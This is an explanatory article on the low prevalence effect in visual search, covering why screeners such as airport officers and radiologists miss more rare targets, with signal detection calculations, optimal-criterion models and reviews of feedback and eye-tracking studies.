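# Low target prevalence and missed targets in visual search and screening

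## Rare targets and how misses are counted

Visual search is the task of looking for one kind of thing among many others, such as a friend in a crowd or a pen on a cluttered desk. In screening, people do this as a job. An airport officer searches X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. A radiologist checks mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, for signs of cancer. An inspector on a production line looks for cracked bottles. The target is what the searcher is looking for, and prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target.

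Screeners usually work at very low prevalence. More than two million women a year attend breast screening in the United Kingdom, and *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that about 0.86% of cases contain a cancer, or eight or nine in every 1,000. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) notes that officers at airport checkpoints also come across very few real threats in carry-on bags.

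People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when the same targets are common. Researchers call this rise in the miss rate the low prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston whose laboratory did much of the work on the effect, summarized it in WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011): "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it."

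### Hits, misses and false alarms

A searcher's decision about whether an item contains a target has four possible outcomes. Reporting a target that is there is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a target that is not there is a false alarm, and passing an item that has none is a correct rejection. In mammography, a missed cancer goes on growing, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary needle biopsy and, as Kunar and colleagues point out, to worry that may last up to a year.

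The hit rate and the miss rate are shares of the items that contain a target, so they sum to 100%. The false alarm rate is a share of the items that contain no target. Because the two groups are counted separately, making targets rarer does not in itself change any of these rates. If a baggage screener treats every bag exactly as before, the miss rate stays the same however rare weapons become, so a miss rate that rises as weapons get rarer shows that the screener's behaviour has changed.

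Overall accuracy lacks this property. At 1% prevalence, someone who answers "no target" to every bag without looking is right 99% of the time and misses every weapon.

Outside the laboratory, the miss rate is hard to measure because its denominator includes the targets that nobody found. A breast screening centre learns of a missed cancer only when the woman develops symptoms or her next screening detects it, which can be three years later. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by placing the targets themselves, but when targets are rare, observers have to judge many images. At 1% prevalence, an observer has to judge 2,000 images to encounter 20 targets, and each miss adds five percentage points to that observer's miss rate.

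### The 2005 experiment

Factory researchers had varied the share of defective parts in inspection tasks decades earlier, and radiologists had asked well before 2005 whether the rarity of disease in screening biases readers of the images. Psychologists who studied visual search mostly did not study prevalence. In their usual method, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, an observer sees a display and answers as quickly and accurately as possible, and the experimenter plots response time against the number of items shown. A typical task is finding a T among Ls. The target was commonly present in half the displays, and observers miss around 5% of targets at that prevalence.

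Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, kept the laboratory method but varied how often the target appeared. Their displays somewhat resembled X-rayed bags, with grey, semi-transparent photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. Twelve observers had to decide whether one of the objects was a tool, and received feedback as points. They missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence; the study also tested 10% prevalence.

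Response times suggested a reason for the extra misses. At 50% prevalence, observers took longer to answer "no" than to find a tool, as expected if they searched most of the display before giving up. At 1%, they answered "no" faster, on average, than they found a tool when they did find one. Anyone who habitually stops that early will miss some targets, though the timing alone does not prove that stopping early caused all the extra misses.

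Two years later Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with a cleaner display, in which the objects did not overlap. Observers looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothing, fruit and vegetables. Ten of the 20 observers could press a key to take back a wrong answer. The other ten could not, as in the 2005 design, and they missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. They received no feedback on their answers. Their miss rate rose even though a notice on the screen announced the prevalence before each set of trials and the instructions warned them not to slip into answering "no" automatically.

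### Telling targets apart, and being willing to say so

A searcher may miss more targets because they have become worse at telling a tool from a toy, or because they demand more evidence before saying "target", even though they can tell the two apart as well as ever. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities with two numbers.

The theory assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a target. Targets give more on average, but the amounts vary, so an odd-looking hairdryer may give more evidence of being a gun than some guns do. If we draw the amounts for targets and non-targets as bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence above which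 the observer says "target", measured from the midpoint between the centres. When c is positive, the observer requires more evidence than the midpoint, which lowers both hits and false alarms.

Both numbers follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, below which that percentage of the area under the curve lies. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

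A hypothetical screener reports 90% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless bags. Since z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. Later the same screener reports only 70% of weapons, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless bags. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and z(1.5%) is −2.17, d′ is now 2.69 and c is 0.82. Misses have tripled from 10% to 30% because the screener's criterion (c) rose, while the ability to tell weapons from other things (d′) barely changed.

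Whether the move to a stricter standard was a mistake depends on prevalence and on how serious each kind of error is. If ten of 1,000 bags hold a weapon, the original standard produces one miss and 99 false alarms, while the stricter one produces three misses and about 15 false alarms. The stricter standard results in far fewer errors but lets two more weapons through. If 500 of the bags held weapons, it would produce about 158 errors, nearly all of them misses, compared with 100 under the original standard.

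The figures from Fleck and Mitroff show much the same pattern as the invented ones. The first three columns below give their average results for the ten observers who could not take back an answer, and the last two are calculated from those averages with the formulas.

| Prevalence | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
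| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, while the criterion rises at each step. However, there are too few false alarms to support such close agreement. With ten observers and the number of tool-free displays in each block, the false alarm rates correspond to roughly seven, four and six false alarms in total. Six more in the rarest condition would lower its d′ to about 3.5. Tools are easy to recognise, so observers seldom see one where there is none. Kunar and colleagues give this shortage of false alarms as a reason why experiments with clear-cut targets reveal little about how false alarms change with prevalence. The general pattern has better support from Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), who combined 62 comparisons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found a large shift in criterion with no reliable change in sensitivity.

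Perfect scores also prevent the calculation of d′ and c, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. This happens when an observer finds all 20 targets in a block or never raises a false alarm. Caruso and colleagues use a common correction, replacing a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0% with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. Twenty hits out of 20 then count as 97.5%. At low prevalence, N is small for targets, so one more or one fewer hit can change an individual's d′ and c considerably.

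The two numbers also don't show how a miss came about, because they depend only on the final answers. In a display of many objects, one observer may look straight at the hammer and decide that it is not a tool, while another stops searching before reaching it. Both misses enter the formulas in the same way. A higher c therefore describes only the answers, and other measurements, such as response times and eye movements, are needed to find out what the observer did.

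### Miss rate and number missed

A higher miss rate does not have to mean more missed targets, though some reports make it look that way because of how the experiments are designed. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a test in which members of the public searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. The same 20 threats appeared once among 40 bags and once among 1,000. The volunteers missed about 20% of the threats at the high prevalence and about 40% at the low one. WBUR reports the counts as about four missed weapons in the first case and eight or nine in the second. The number of misses rose with the rate because the experimenters lowered prevalence by adding harmless bags and kept the number of threats fixed.

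This is a good way to isolate the effect of prevalence, since the threats are identical. At an airport, however, the number of bags is roughly fixed, so when weapons become rarer there are fewer of them to miss. Suppose 1,000 bags pass through, with the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. At 50% prevalence there are 500 weapons, and with a miss rate of 7%, 35 get through. At 1% prevalence there are ten, and with a miss rate of 30%, three get through. The miss rate more than quadruples, but the number of missed weapons falls by over 90%.

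In a fixed stream of bags, the number of missed weapons rises only if the miss rate grows faster than prevalence shrinks. A miss rate of 7% can grow only about fourteenfold before it reaches 100%. So if weapons become more than about fourteen times rarer, fewer of them get through than before, even if the screener misses every one.

A "no target" answer is also more reliable when targets are rare, even though the screener misses a larger share of them. Ignoring false alarms, the screener in the 50% case passes 535 bags, of which 35 hold a weapon, or about one in 15. In the 1% case, three of the 993 cleared bags hold a weapon, or about one in 330.

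The count of missed weapons thus measures how much danger remains, and it falls mostly because weapons are scarce. Isolating the low prevalence effect requires holding the number of weapons constant again. If 1,000 bags contain ten weapons, screeners would miss 0.7 of them on average at the 7% miss rate for common weapons, and three at the 30% rate for rare ones. The difference of 2.3 misses per 1,000 bags is the most that a remedy could prevent by making screeners find rare weapons as reliably as common ones.

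## How the standard for saying "target" shifts

People adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, and this may be a sensible response to the odds. Signal detection theory lets us test this idea by calculating the best criterion from how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is, then comparing it with the one people adopt.

### The best criterion for a known prevalence

Suppose an observer knows that a share p of the items contain a target. The next item gives evidence x, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The likelihood ratio is the height of the target curve at x divided by the height of the non-target curve at x. It is how many times more likely a target is than a non-target to give that much evidence.

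If correct answers cost nothing, the observer should say "target" whenever a "no" would have the higher expected cost:

p × (height of target curve) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (height of non-target curve) × (cost of a false alarm)

Rearranged, this means that the likelihood ratio has to exceed a threshold, which the theory calls β (beta). It equals (1 − p)/p multiplied by the cost of a false alarm over the cost of a miss. In natural logarithms the product becomes a sum:

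ln β = ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The remaining step turns β into a position on the evidence scale. At the midpoint the two curves have the same height, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. For bell curves of equal width, the logarithm changes in a straight line on either side of the midpoint, and at x it equals d′ × x. The observer should therefore place the criterion where d′ × c = ln β, so that

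c = ln β / d′

If an observer has a d′ of 2.5 and both errors are equally serious, the best criterion is the natural log of the ratio of non-targets to targets, divided by 2.5. At 50% prevalence the ratio is 1, ln 1 is 0, and the best criterion is 0. At 10% the ratio is 9, ln 9 is 2.20, and the best criterion is 0.88. At 1% the ratio is 99, ln 99 is 4.60, and the best criterion is 1.84. The miss rate is the share of the target curve below the criterion.

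| Prevalence | Best c | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Misses per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 11% | 53 | 53 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% | 36 | 15 |
| 1% | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 |

So an ideal observer, who never tires and never skips part of an image, misses almost three-quarters of the targets at 1% prevalence. Keeping the criterion at 0 would cut the misses from seven to one per 1,000 items but would add more than 100 false alarms. If all errors count equally, examining the images is only slightly better than answering "no" to everything, because the ideal observer makes about eight errors per 1,000 items and always answering "no" produces ten.

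In screening, a miss is usually far more harmful than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as harmful, the cost term is ln(1/99), or −4.60, which exactly cancels the prevalence term at 1% prevalence. The best criterion then returns to 0 and the miss rate to 11%. At the 0.86% prevalence that Kunar and colleagues cite for British breast screening, a miss would have to be about 115 times as harmful as a false alarm to cancel the prevalence term. If a miss were only ten times as harmful, an observer using the best criterion at 1% prevalence would still miss 37% of targets.

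A high miss rate may therefore be rational when the goal is to make as few errors as possible, but not when the goal is to prevent deaths.

The best shift also depends on how well the observer can tell targets from non-targets. With a d′ of 4, the best criterion at 1% prevalence is 1.15 if misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the miss rate is 20%. Clear targets provide strong evidence that can outweigh their rarity, so people looking for them have less reason to become strict than people looking for faint ones.

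### How far people shift

The test is easier if we compare changes in the criterion instead of its level. As long as the costs are the same at both prevalences, the cost term cancels when we subtract one criterion from the other, so we do not need to know how bad the observers thought a miss was.

The averages from Fleck and Mitroff's tool search and from *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* allow this comparison. In the second study, 141 people reported 58% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%, with false alarm rates of 2% and 0.4%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.3 and criteria (c) of 0.93 and 1.45. The table compares the observed rises in c with those calculated from the formula.

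| Experiment | Change in prevalence | Observed rise in c | Best rise in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% to 10% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% to 2% | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* | 50% to 10% | 0.53 | 0.94 |

In all three comparisons people became stricter, as they should, but made only about 55% to 75% of the optimal shift. By this measure, people underreact to rarity. If the 141 people had made the full shift from their starting standard, they would have missed about 76% of the targets at 10% prevalence, rather than the 60% they did miss. These calculations use group averages with few false alarms, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

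The observers' starting values of c fit the formula less well. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, c should be 0 at 50% prevalence, but it was 0.59 in one experiment and 0.93 in the other. Taken literally, both groups behaved as though a false alarm were eight or nine times as bad as a miss. A more likely explanation, at least in part, is that the observers never looked at some of the targets they missed, since such misses also raise c.

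Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, offer a different account of the shift, in which people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. At 50% prevalence, a neutral criterion achieves this balance. At low prevalence there are so many non-targets that most errors under a neutral criterion would be false alarms, so the observer has to become stricter to restore the balance. Schwark and colleagues gave observers false reports of misses to make them less strict. For a d′ of 2.5, someone who balanced the two counts exactly would miss 27% of targets at 10% prevalence and 52% at 1%, compared with 36% and 72% for the ideal observer. Their criterion would shift about 70% as far as the ideal observer's, which is close to what people do.

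However, observers did not make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff's observers made about 14 misses for each false alarm at 50% prevalence, ten at 10% and 11 at 2%. For the 141 people, the ratio was 21 to one at 50% and 17 to one at 10%. The ratio stayed fairly steady in both groups as prevalence fell, whereas the ideal observer in the first table goes from one miss per false alarm to about seven. People may be keeping to a mix of errors they are used to, but Fleck and Mitroff's observers received no feedback, so they could not have done this by counting their errors.

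Other work fits the rational account better. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, applied Bayesian decision theory, of which the formula above is one case, to partly visible displays. A conference abstract by Lee, Vilares and a colleague describes a similar task, in which 56 people looked for a T among Ls at 25% or 50% prevalence, with none, 30% or 60% of the display visible. When nothing is visible, people can rely only on prevalence, which should matter less as more of the display becomes visible. Participants' decisions shifted in the directions the Bayesian account predicts, though not necessarily by the predicted amounts.

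The formula also assumes that the observer knows p. In practice, people are told the prevalence or learn it from experience, and Zhang and Houpt cite decision-making research in which people treated the same probability differently depending on how they had learned it. Learning from experience also takes time. In *The Dynamics of Experimentally Induced Criterion Shifts*, Brown and Steyvers alternated blocks of easy and difficult decisions and tracked people's criteria from trial to trial. The criteria changed slowly and lagged behind the changes in the task. A partial shift may therefore mean that some observers were still adjusting when the block ended.

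### Two decisions behind one answer

People who search for rare targets also answer "no" faster, which a shift in criterion alone doesn't explain. Perhaps people become quick and careless with whichever answer they give most often. If so, the extra misses come from answering quickly, and people should also become quick and careless in answering "yes" when nearly every item contains a target.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) placed a target in 98% of simulated bags. The criterion shifted in the opposite direction from its shift at low prevalence, and observers made more false alarms. Their "yes" answers, now by far the most common, did not get faster, but their "no" answers became much slower. The more common answer is therefore not always faster, and Wolfe and Van Wert rejected the idea that a trade-off between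 speed and accuracy explains the misses at low prevalence.

In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials, between almost every bag containing a target and almost none. The observers' criterion and the time they took to say "no" followed the wave, but their sensitivity and the time they took to say "yes" did not change with prevalence. Observers therefore keep adjusting as recent experience accumulates, rather than falling into one fixed "rare target" state.

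Wolfe and Van Wert inferred from these results that a searcher makes two kinds of decision. The searcher uses the criterion to decide whether each object that attracts attention is the target. If the object is not the target, the searcher uses the quitting threshold to decide whether to keep looking or to stop and answer "no". Low prevalence makes the searcher stricter about each object and more willing to stop. A model with only an overall criterion cannot account for both the answers and their timing.

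Both decisions affect the calculated value of c. Suppose a screener with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% begins stopping halfway through each bag. If both rates halve, to 45% and 5%, c rises from 0 to 0.89 even though the screener judges each object exactly as before. But d′ also falls, from 2.56 to 1.52, which would not happen if the screener had only adopted a stricter criterion. Experiments in which d′ holds steady are therefore hard to explain by early stopping alone.

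Other researchers dispute the assumption in Wolfe and Van Wert's model that a searcher who stops without finding a target always answers "no". Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, point out that false alarms are very common at high prevalence and examine whether people guess "yes" without having found anything. An earlier experiment, reported in *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), suggests that they do. Participants could click on the target or, if they had not seen it, press a button to say that it was there anyway. They used the button more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common.

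Such guesses count as hits whenever a target is present. Part of the higher hit rate at high prevalence may therefore come from lucky guesses about targets that nobody saw, and these guesses stop when targets become rare. An inspector who has to point to the defect cannot benefit from guessing in this way, so experiments that ask only for "yes" or "no" may overstate how much more people find when targets are common.

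*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports results from a task without separate trials, in which the observer watches for a target to appear. Rarer targets still led to more misses, but false alarms did not change. The paper's explanation is that people guess about a trial ("most of these had a target, so this one probably does"), and without trials they have nothing to guess about. Fewer hits with the same number of false alarms means a lower d′, so a change of criterion cannot be the whole explanation for this task.

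### What the combined studies show

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have tested whether low prevalence changes the criterion, sensitivity or both. Todd Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the 2005 experiment, published the earlier one in 2017. It covered 37 comparisons from 13 publications and found that the criterion shifts but sensitivity does not. The later one, by Caruso and colleagues, covered 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, from 1% to 30%, with a medium one, from 40% to 60%.

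To combine experiments with different tasks, they expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among observers. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g for the criterion means that c was higher, and observers were stricter, when targets were rare.

For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. If criteria are normally distributed, about 96% of observers at low prevalence would have a criterion above the medium-prevalence average. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. A positive value would mean slightly better sensitivity when targets were more common. The interval includes zero, but there could still be a small real loss of sensitivity at low prevalence.

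The size of the shift varied widely between experiments. Caruso and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should usually fall, of −3.50 to −0.10 for the criterion. We should expect a new experiment to find a stricter standard at low prevalence, but the shift could be very large or too small to matter. For sensitivity, the interval was −0.66 to 0.92, so a new study could find an increase or a decrease.

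The average of −1.80 may overstate the criterion shift. Smaller and less precise studies reported bigger shifts than larger ones did, a pattern that appears when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are a more likely cause, and they argue that unpublished results could hardly overturn an effect of this size. Their argument is good support for the existence of the effect, but weaker support for its size. They also could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions, because the publications did not report enough data.

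The shift grew with the gap between the two prevalences, by about 0.05 in g for each percentage point, and the relation looked roughly linear within the range studied. The best criterion, however, rises at a fixed d′ in proportion to ln((1 − p)/p), which goes from 1.1 at 25% prevalence to 2.2 at 10%, 3.9 at 2% and 6.2 at 0.2%. A straight line and this curve differ most at the lowest prevalences. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the analysis lay between 2% and 5%, and few experiments of any kind have tested prevalences below 1%, where breast screening operates. The meta-analysis therefore cannot show how strict people become at the prevalences that matter most to screeners.

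Horowitz had found smaller shifts in searches of simulated baggage and larger ones in searches for simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues could not confirm either result, though they had too few experiments with shapes for a reliable test. The size of the shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between experiments with and without a time limit.

Besides the prevalence gap, only feedback after every trial made a reliable difference to the criterion shift. The shift was larger by 0.97 in g in experiments where observers learned after each trial whether they were right than in experiments without feedback, but the confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). Something else that goes along with feedback could be responsible, because the analysis tested one characteristic at a time and mostly compared experiments that different teams ran with different tasks. Summaries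 at the end of each block made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for them came from a single publication.

### When observers get no feedback

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues reported in *Science* a result that seemed to contradict the low prevalence effect. They showed people dots one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. As dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, people became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. Their judgements of whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical shifted in the same way as threatening faces and unethical proposals became rarer. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change, because the category seemed to expand as its members became scarce.

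Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether the earlier result arose because participants had received no feedback. They had 60 people judge dots online, once with feedback after every dot and once without, and analysed the results of 51. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the colour range. Without notice, this share fell to 10% for the next 400 dots. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after the change, consistent with the low prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Sensitivity remained largely unchanged.

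Lyu and colleagues explain the reversal by what observers can keep track of. Consider the case of an observer who reports 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of non-targets, whatever the prevalence. In 200 trials at 50% prevalence, this observer would say "target" 100 times and make ten misses and ten false alarms. In 200 trials at 10% prevalence, the same observer would say "target" only 36 times and make two misses and 18 false alarms.

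With feedback, the observer learns that nine errors in ten are now false alarms and has a reason to become stricter. Without feedback, the observer can notice only that "target" answers have dropped from 100 to 36. An observer who suspects that the drop comes from a shift in their own standard, rather than from targets becoming rarer, will try to correct it by saying "target" more readily.

The reversal is a problem for the claim that people shift rationally. An observer who took the drop from 100 to 36 as evidence about prevalence would conclude that targets had become rare and would become stricter, with or without feedback. The instructions had warned that some series could contain many blue dots and others only a few. People without feedback became more lenient instead, so they do not seem to be working out the prevalence and applying the best criterion for it. However, there is no fact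 about where blue begins, and without feedback each observer was free to decide. Whether a suitcase contains a gun does not depend on the observer's definition, so that category has less room to expand.

A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, showed that the effects of feedback can last after it stops. People who began without feedback became more willing to say "target" when targets became rare. Those who had just finished the feedback condition did not, and their answers were about as strict as they had been at the end of it. They had learned that targets were rare and continued to answer accordingly.

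In both experiments, when targets were rare and people received feedback, they also sometimes rejected even the bluest dots and the most rounded shapes. A stricter criterion does not readily explain these misses, because there should have been little doubt about such clear targets. Lyu and colleagues suggest that some of the misses come from answering too fast, since responses were generally somewhat quicker at low prevalence.

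In visual search, withholding feedback seems to shrink the shift more often than it reverses it. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared 80% and 20% prevalence in a search for a T among Ls. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets and searched for less time when targets were rare. A separate group of 98 without feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time but made more false alarms at low prevalence. Cox interprets the false alarms as a sign that the target category had expanded. But an expanded category should also produce more hits, and an increase in false alarms alone could equally mean that people had become worse at telling Ts from Ls.

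In 2024, Jiali Song and Benjamin Wolfe (not the Wolfe of the 2005 experiment) studied how people detect road hazards. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary of the study, rare hazards produced the low prevalence effect only when participants received feedback. Without feedback, participants were more willing to report a hazard, but not by enough to count as prevalence-induced concept change. Studies of unfamiliar faces, fingerprints, blood cells and skin lesions also found the low prevalence effect with feedback. Without it, they found a weak effect, no effect or a slight reversal.

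Screeners rarely learn immediately whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments with feedback on every trial may overestimate the low prevalence effect in screening. But people can also learn that targets are rare in other ways. Fleck and Mitroff's observers became stricter without feedback, perhaps because they had been reading the prevalence on the screen. Experienced radiologists also know that few mammograms contain a cancer. In this respect, they are more like the people in Lyu's second experiment who had already done the feedback condition than those who started without feedback. They may well keep a strict criterion even if nobody tells them the outcome of each case.

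## How searchers stop looking sooner

Wolfe and Van Wert's account of when a searcher gives up builds on a 1996 model by Marvin Chun and Jeremy Wolfe. The model describes how people end a search without examining everything and how each result changes the length of the next search.

### Chun and Wolfe's model

Search has two stages in this model. In the first, the searcher takes in the whole display at once and gives every item a score, called its activation. An item gets a high score if it stands out from its surroundings or shares features with the target. When someone is looking for guns in an X-rayed bag, a hairdryer scores high and a folded shirt scores low. In the second stage, the searcher examines items one at a time, starting with the highest score, and decides whether each one is the target.

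The searcher answers "yes" on finding an item that looks like the target, and "no" after examining every item that scores above the activation threshold without finding the target. A higher activation threshold leaves fewer items to examine, so the searcher gives up sooner, which means a lower quitting threshold. If six of the 20 objects in a bag score above the activation threshold and none is the target, the searcher examines those six and passes the bag. A gun mostly covered by a laptop may score too low to be examined, and the searcher then misses it.

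The searcher then raises the activation threshold a little after a correct "no", which shortens the next search, and lowers it after a miss, which lengthens the next search. Response times in Chun and Wolfe's experiments followed this pattern, with "no" answers speeding up gradually over a run of correct ones and slowing sharply after a miss. According to *Efficient search termination without task experience*, the rule fits data from a task with hundreds of trials very well, even though the searcher needs no prior knowledge of search.

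When targets are rare, almost every "no" response is correct. Searchers therefore keep shortening their searches, and they seldom have a miss that would make them search longer again.

### What the rule would do on its own

A simplified version shows how strong this pull is. It is only an illustration, with invented step sizes. Suppose that each correct "no" shortens the search by one step, each miss lengthens it by k steps, and hits leave it unchanged. There are no false alarms. If p is the prevalence and m the miss rate, correct "no" answers make up a share 1 − p of all trials and misses make up a share p × m. The length of the search stops drifting when the two kinds of adjustment cancel:

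1 − p = k × p × m

The process therefore balances at a miss rate of m = (1 − p) / (k × p). The table applies this formula to 1,000 bags with k = 10, which means one miss undoes the effect of ten correct "no" answers.

| Prevalence | Correct "no" answers | Misses needed to balance them | Targets in the bags | Miss rate at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
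| 1% | 990 | 99 | 10 | none possible |

At 1% prevalence, there are too few targets for misses to offset the shortening of the search. Over 1,000 trials, a searcher who missed all ten targets would lengthen the search by only 100 steps while shortening it by 990. With k = 10, shortening outweighs lengthening in this way at any prevalence below one in 11.

Real searchers do far better than this. Fleck and Mitroff's observers missed 19% of tools at 10% prevalence, and Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed 30% at 1%. Reproducing Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates would require a k of about 14 at 50% prevalence and 330 at 1%. People may well react more strongly to a miss when targets are rare, but a reaction more than 20 times as strong is hard to believe. More likely, people do some minimum amount of searching no matter how many times in a row they have correctly said "no".

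A fixed minimum search length does not fit the data either. Suppose the shortest search that someone will accept misses 30% of targets. With k = 10, the search would reach that minimum at 25% prevalence, and the miss rate would stay at 30% at any lower prevalence. Yet Fleck and Mitroff's miss rate still rose as prevalence fell from 10% to 2%. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found that the hit rate followed the logarithm of prevalence, so it kept falling as targets became extremely rare. Perhaps people cut their search by less and less as it gets shorter. The stricter criterion for each object could also account for some of the continued rise in misses.

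### Deciding when to stop without feedback

Chun and Wolfe's rule also requires the searcher to find out about misses, but Fleck and Mitroff's observers never did and screeners rarely do.

Such searchers do learn how long it takes to find the targets they find. *How did I miss that?* describes a search in which people held eight possible targets in mind. Four were specific objects, which are quick to find, and four were categories of object, which take longer. When the two kinds were mixed, people missed a relatively high proportion of the category targets, as we would expect if they had learned from the quick finds to stop early.

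Searchers who learn how long to look from the targets they find may not notice that they are stopping too soon. Someone who gives up after three seconds will only find targets that take less than three seconds to find, so three seconds will seem long enough to them.

People can also search according to how likely they expect a target to be. Ishibashi and Kita (2014), in *Probability cueing influences miss rate and decision criterion in visual searches*, gave observers cues to the probability of a target, which changed their miss rate, their decision criterion and the time they took to answer "no" when there was no target. A rule that adjusts only after correct answers and misses does not account for such cues.

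It makes sense to search for less time when a target is unlikely. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes stopping as a trade-off between the time saved and the risk of missing the target, and prevalence changes the terms of that trade. Suppose a screener has examined half the objects in a bag, in no particular order, and found nothing. The chance that the other half contains a weapon is

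p × ½ / (1 − p × ½)

If a screener has examined half the objects and found no weapon, the chance that the other half contains one is one in three at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence it is about one in 200, so examining the second half takes just as long but is far less likely to turn up a weapon. The chance is lower still if the screener started with the most suspicious objects, as in Chun and Wolfe's model. Whether it is wise to stop there depends on the harm a missed weapon would do, as does the choice of criterion.

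### Response times

In the 2005 experiment and many later ones, people answered "no" faster when targets were rare, which is consistent with a shorter search. Becker and colleagues found a small effect of this kind even in a part of their study where a quick answer saved no time, because every display stayed on the screen for six seconds. People took an average of 4.20 seconds to say "no" at 40% prevalence and 3.94 seconds at 10%. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction.

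The extra misses at low prevalence do not always come with shorter searches. *No stone unturned* reports experiments in which participants looked for a T on the sides of virtual cubes, which they had to rotate to see every face. They missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%, but the time they spent on target-free trials did not fall reliably. Doubling the number of cubes from four to eight, to test how much effort people would put into a complete search, did not change this. The extra misses in this task therefore need some explanation besides a shorter search. Turning a cube may help people keep track of which sides they have not checked, making it harder to stop early without noticing.

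Even when response times do fall, the reason is ambiguous. Searchers may be examining fewer objects, so that they sometimes never look at the target, or spending less time on each object, so that they sometimes look at the target but dismiss it too quickly.

### Where the eyes went

Experimenters can distinguish these cases by using eye tracking to check whether the observer's eyes landed on each missed target. A miss is a search error if they never did, and an identification error if they did but the observer still answered "no". Peltier and Becker (2016) used this distinction to test the two-decision account, under which a lower quitting threshold should produce more search errors and a stricter criterion should produce more identification errors.

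According to Becker and colleagues' summary of the results, people found the same target about twice as often at 50% prevalence as at 10%. At 10% prevalence, search errors made up 76% of the misses and identification errors the other 24%. Observers also examined fewer items before answering "no" when targets were rare, as expected if they were giving up sooner.

The 76% figure covers all misses at 10% prevalence, including those that would have happened if targets had been common, so it does not mean that early stopping caused 76% of the low prevalence effect. Calculating that share would require comparing search errors at 10% and 50% prevalence. If search errors already accounted for 90% of misses at 50% prevalence, for instance, identification errors would have grown faster than search errors as targets became rarer.

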